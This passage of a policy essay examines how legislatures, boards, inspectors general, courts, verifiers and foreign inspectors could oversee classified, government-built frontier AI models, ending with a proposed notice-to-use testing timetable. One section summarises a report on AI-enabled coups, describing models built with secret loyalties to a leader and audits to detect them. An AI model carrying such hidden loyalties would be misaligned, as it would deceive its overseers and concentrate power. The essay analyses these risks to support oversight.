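Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national-security AI through a statute modeled on the covert-action law, under which the president must approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. She also suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent expert staff.

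Patel objects that notification laws assume separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system on a battlefield may run continuously. She also asks whether legislators could understand what they received. Her first objection is much weaker for building a model than for using one. A large training run starts on a particular day, on a machine an inspector can find, and engineers can estimate beforehand how much computing power it will take.

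A permanent staff would help with expertise, but it might not keep the committee skeptical. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 and abolished in 1977, had a legal right to full and current information from the Atomic Energy Commission. The committee still became one of nuclear power's strongest promoters. Several of its leading members came from states with large nuclear sites, such as New Mexico and Washington. A joint committee on AI would need some members whose states or districts have no laboratory or data center to protect.

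Congress took smaller steps in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which, according to Lawfare, increased congressional oversight of autonomous weapons. The act also required the Pentagon to adopt a standard way of assessing its AI models and to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain that senior Pentagon officials will make policy through that committee, so the department will still be assessing itself.

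Critics on both left and right want limits on the executive's power over AI. The left-leaning Center for American Progress says Congress must not let any president have sole control of such a powerful sector. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. Both are mainly concerned with government power over private companies, but a president with that much power could also shield a federal model from scrutiny.

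### A cleared board

Deeks also suggests an expert board, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small agency whose members hold security clearances and review counterterrorism programs. That board has already reported on facial recognition at airports. Patel calls this kind of oversight critical because the board is independent but can read classified files. She thinks it would need a much broader mission and more money to cover national-security AI.

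The closest precedent for safety oversight is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which secured safety improvements at nuclear weapons plants but has had only one member since October 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a similar weakness because President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it with one member and no quorum.

An AI oversight board should be able to inspect sites and publish findings without a quorum, and need one only for formal recommendations. Congress could also let members stay until the Senate confirms their successors. A president could then no longer empty the board by failing to nominate replacements, but could still do so by dismissing members.

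### What happened to the inspectors general

An inspector general audits a department from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. Many of these offices already have staff with security clearances, and they can issue subpoenas, so adding AI specialists would be the quickest way to get some oversight of a classified model. The defense secretary can legally block an audit that touches certain secrets, but must tell Congress.

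On January 24, 2025, Trump fired 17 inspectors general. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued because they had not proved irreparable harm. In October he fired another without proper notice. By early 2026 he had fired at least 21, according to *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's report for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

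The offices also lost about 12% of their staff between 2024 and 2026. The Defense Department's office shrank from 1,874 people to 1,616, and one of the Treasury's offices shrank from 224 to 156. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* puts the average loss at cabinet departments higher, at nearly 20%, possibly because its average doesn't weight offices by size. In the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, inspectors at these departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports than in the same months of 2020 to 2024.

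Smaller staffs could explain the drop in reports, so it is weak evidence of political pressure. The backgrounds of the replacements are better evidence, since six of the eight new inspectors general Pasternak cites had held political or policy posts under Trump. One of them, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, had advised the director of national intelligence, whose office he then had to oversee. At Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason cut entire sections about the loss of primary-care doctors from a report. She told staff that the sections were outside the report's scope, and later told NOTUS that her office was still independent.

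The public knows about those cuts because NOTUS obtained the drafts. An employee who leaked a classified draft about an AI model could go to prison, so similar cuts might never become public.

An evaluator that the president can't dismiss still needs agencies to answer its questions. An employee of the Government Accountability Office told NOTUS that the office had not started a couple of jobs the previous year because they "were not going to go anywhere".

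### Judges in closed court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents. Deeks expects its judges to ask about the training data and error rates of any AI system behind a surveillance request. Patel isn't sure they would, and proposes that Congress require the government to disclose this information. She also wants the judges to examine AI when they review the rules for a much larger program, which targeted the communications of nearly 300,000 foreigners in 2024. Congress could then order officials to consider declassifying important opinions on AI, as it already does for new interpretations of surveillance law.

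Court review would be a useful check on surveillance, but the government doesn't need court approval to train a model. Congress could require approval. Judges would then have to assess an engineering forecast, usually after hearing only from the government's lawyers. They are better suited to narrower disputes, such as whether an agency gave its inspectors the files they were entitled to by statute.

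### Accredited verifiers when the client is a state

An independent verification organization is a licensed group of experts that tests whether an AI system meets set requirements. California created a voluntary license for such groups in September 2026, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers twice a year.

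Kalkar and colleagues detail how to keep these verifiers independent of the companies they test. Some of their conditions would also work for a state developer, but several would not.

| Condition for testing a company | If a state built the model |
|---|---|
| The verifier lists the access it needs, and an arbitrator's ruling on disputes is final | Works only if a statute binds the executive, which also controls clearances |
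| "Insufficient evidence" is a valid finding | Works without the developer's cooperation |
| The company gets the full report and the public gets a short statement | Works if a cleared committee also gets the full report |
| Companies pay into a common fund and can't choose their tester | Doesn't work if the developer's government controls the fund |
| A separate body licenses the testers | Doesn't work if the body answers to the same executive |
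| A regulator or court decides what to do about the findings | Doesn't work if the regulator and the developer share a superior |

Letting reviewers find the evidence insufficient may be the most useful condition, because a developer then can't pass by withholding files. State bodies do fail to produce them. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, relied on an outside software company for data about its own system and failed to give the state auditor complete and timely records.

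The common fund would be difficult even with the legislature's help. In 2025 the Trump administration withheld money that Congress had approved for the council that coordinates the inspectors general, and the council had to furlough 25 people.

Kalkar and colleagues say that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but leave political and ideological conflicts to further research. This is a serious gap for government-built models because a state's secondary interest is often prestige or rivalry. Financial disclosure would not reveal that an evaluator badly wants the country to win an AI race.

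### An industry-funded regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is funded by the brokerage industry and regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

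The Council's experts worry about industry funding and secrecy. FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national-security asset, but an AI tester's work soon would. The tester would also be a prime target for spies because it would have early access to every leading company's models.

Congress could require federal laboratories to submit their models to a FINRA-style body too, but the body would have little power over them. FINRA can make brokers obey because a firm it expels can't do business with the public, whereas a weapons laboratory doesn't depend on public customers. The body's funders would also include the government's AI suppliers, so OpenAI might help pay for tests of a federal model based on its own.

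One suggestion from the Council on Foreign Relations experts would apply better to government-built models. They want neutral funders to pay for defining "safe" and "tested", and industry to pay for shared testing tools. A team with security clearances could use the same standards and tools on a secret model without the laboratory having to join anything. That would make it harder for an agency to set itself an easier test.

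### A single government project

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, has considered whether Western governments should merge their countries' leading AI efforts into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that one project would probably be worse than several. A single project would end racing among Western companies, but China might speed up in response. It might be easier to guard but would attract more serious attacks. The deciding concern was concentration of power, because without competing projects, fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose abuse.

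Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* describes how a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Insiders could also build a secret loyalty into a model, or keep its most powerful abilities for themselves. The report recommends auditing models for hidden loyalties, sharing access among several independent groups, and buying AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A government that relied on a single national model could not follow the last recommendation.

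For a single project, Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the model, limiting the project's ties to the rest of the government, publishing its risk analyses, and barring the project from political lobbying. But the 2024 note also raises the question of what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring these rules, and offers no good answer.

People who favor government control have several replies. Schneier on Security proposes that if the leading AI companies fail financially, the United States should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI came from humanity's collective work, and that taxpayers who bail out the industry should own it. Some supporters of a single project add that every extra developer adds another chance of something going badly wrong.

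*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) argues that publicly accountable institutions should build and host open models. It points out that companies often publish a model's parameters but not its training data. A public laboratory could publish both. This is a good argument for open national models, but it doesn't apply to classified ones.

Democratic control also has to withstand patronage and political interference. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* quotes OECD findings that state-owned companies remain vulnerable to both. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggests that leaders might respond to the danger of a coup by putting allies in charge of supervising AI laboratories. That has seemed less far-fetched since 2025, given who has replaced the fired inspectors general. OpenAI's *A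 Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also says representative government should decide how to manage the gravest risks, but it lists independent oversight as one of the requirements for such governance.

### Inspectors from other countries

Foreign inspectors don't work for the president or ruler whose model they are checking. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s. Inspectors don't always need to see everything. In 2004 Brazil reached a compromise with the UN's nuclear agency that let it keep its uranium centrifuges partly hidden while inspectors checked the material going in and out.

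Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without examining the model. That might show that a government had not trained anything above an agreed size, but not whether a model helps with biological weapons. Inspectors would have to test the model to learn that, and few governments would let a rival do so. Allies are more plausible inspectors, and Deeks lists them among the possible checks because they see some American tools and can withhold cooperation. However, an ally that depends on those tools may be reluctant to complain.

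Countries that built a model together could monitor each other from inside the project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the possibility of AGI leading to a world government makes it more desirable for democracies to run the first AGI project jointly, under a temporary arrangement. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes what such a project might involve. Several governments would find it hard to keep the project's secrets, but any one of them would also find it hard to hide a failed test from the others.

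On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, the EU, China, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia, but not the UAE. The compact would reach most of the states that both develop and regulate AI models if members applied disclosure and independent checks to their own laboratories, not only to companies.

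### A classified model, from notice to use

Congress could combine several of these proposals in one statute. Suppose a defense agency wants to train a model for intelligence and cyber work, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a machine the size of Solstice, the Department of Energy's planned supercomputer. On the earlier assumption about chip speed, training would take about 15 days. A report filed two weeks after training began would therefore come too late to affect much.

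| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 60 days before training | The agency notifies a cleared board and a joint committee's staff |
| 0 to 15 | Training |
| 15 to 45 | Outside testing |
| 45 | The report goes to the agency and the committee |
| 60 | Earliest use |

The agency's notice would state the model's purpose, its size, the kinds of data, the planned tests and how the agency would prevent theft. The board would belong to Congress, because the Supreme Court has left Congress some room to protect the heads of bodies that assist it.

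The board would choose the model's testers, including weapons scientists from a laboratory that had no part in developing it and staff from an accredited private verifier. They would work inside the agency's building so that no copy of the model had to leave. The developers would not see the test questions in advance.

A named officer at the agency could halt the model at any time, as in British military aviation. Giving an outsider that power is harder in the United States. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a congressional board probably couldn't order a halt, and under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can't give one of its committees a veto. But Congress can attach conditions to money. The statute could forbid spending on the model's use until the agency's head certifies that the testers got full access and that the committee has had their report for 15 days. The 15 days would start even if the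 testers missed their deadline, so the board couldn't block a model by stalling.

An agency could still use a model that failed its tests unless Congress passed a law to stop it before a waiting period ended. In an emergency, the president could also issue a written 30-day waiver of the waiting period. In Britain, Parliament could go further and let a civil regulator stop the model, as it already lets one stop work at warhead factories.

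The board would publish whether testing took place, whether the testers had full access, whether they found a serious problem, and whether the agency fixed it. It would not name the model or the dangerous ability. The public would also get a yearly count of emergency waivers.

If the agency denied access, the testers would report insufficient evidence and the money would stay blocked. An official who spent it anyway would break the Antideficiency Act, which carries up to two years in prison. But prosecutors seem never to have used the act, and the Justice Department, which would bring the case, answers to the president. A lawsuit by the board might fail too. In 2002 a judge dismissed the Government Accountability Office's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force because the office lacked standing to sue.

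That leaves Congress, which could cut the agency's next budget. A Congress that agreed with the president might do nothing, but both it and voters would at least know about the refusal.

### The race with rivals

Many officials will object that their country can't accept such delays while its rivals keep going. War on the Rocks warns that sudden government pauses push developers and foreign governments toward Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. That is a fair criticism of the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic, which came without a timetable, but it matters less for a classified model because it has no customers who could switch to a competitor.

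Under the timetable above, each model would wait 45 days after training. Leading developers release a model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If the laboratory trained the next model during the wait, each model would arrive 45 days late but still two months after the last, so the delay would not build up. A country with a 90-day lead would keep 45 days of it. That is a substantial loss, and it would grow if the board had too few testers and models had to queue. But developers usually spend some weeks refining a model after training, and testers could work during that time.

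Oversight can also protect a country's lead, since a rival that steals a model catches up immediately and the board would check the agency's security before training began. Forethought argues that a larger lead gives a country more time to slow down when the danger is greatest, but that a government that built its project to beat China may find it politically hard to pause. If Congress had already written a waiting period into law, the pause would not depend on someone deciding to stop under pressure.

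According to Lawfare, the old view that the United States must choose between government testing and AI dominance is losing influence, since the Trump administration has itself shown interest in testing, though inconsistently. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that nothing requires the government to disclose how it tests companies' models.

The race to build frontier AI justifies setting short deadlines for testing, providing enough testers and allowing emergency waivers. It hardly justifies hiding whether a model was tested, because rivals would learn almost nothing from knowing this. Officials may come to treat every release as an emergency, but a yearly count of waivers would make that visible.
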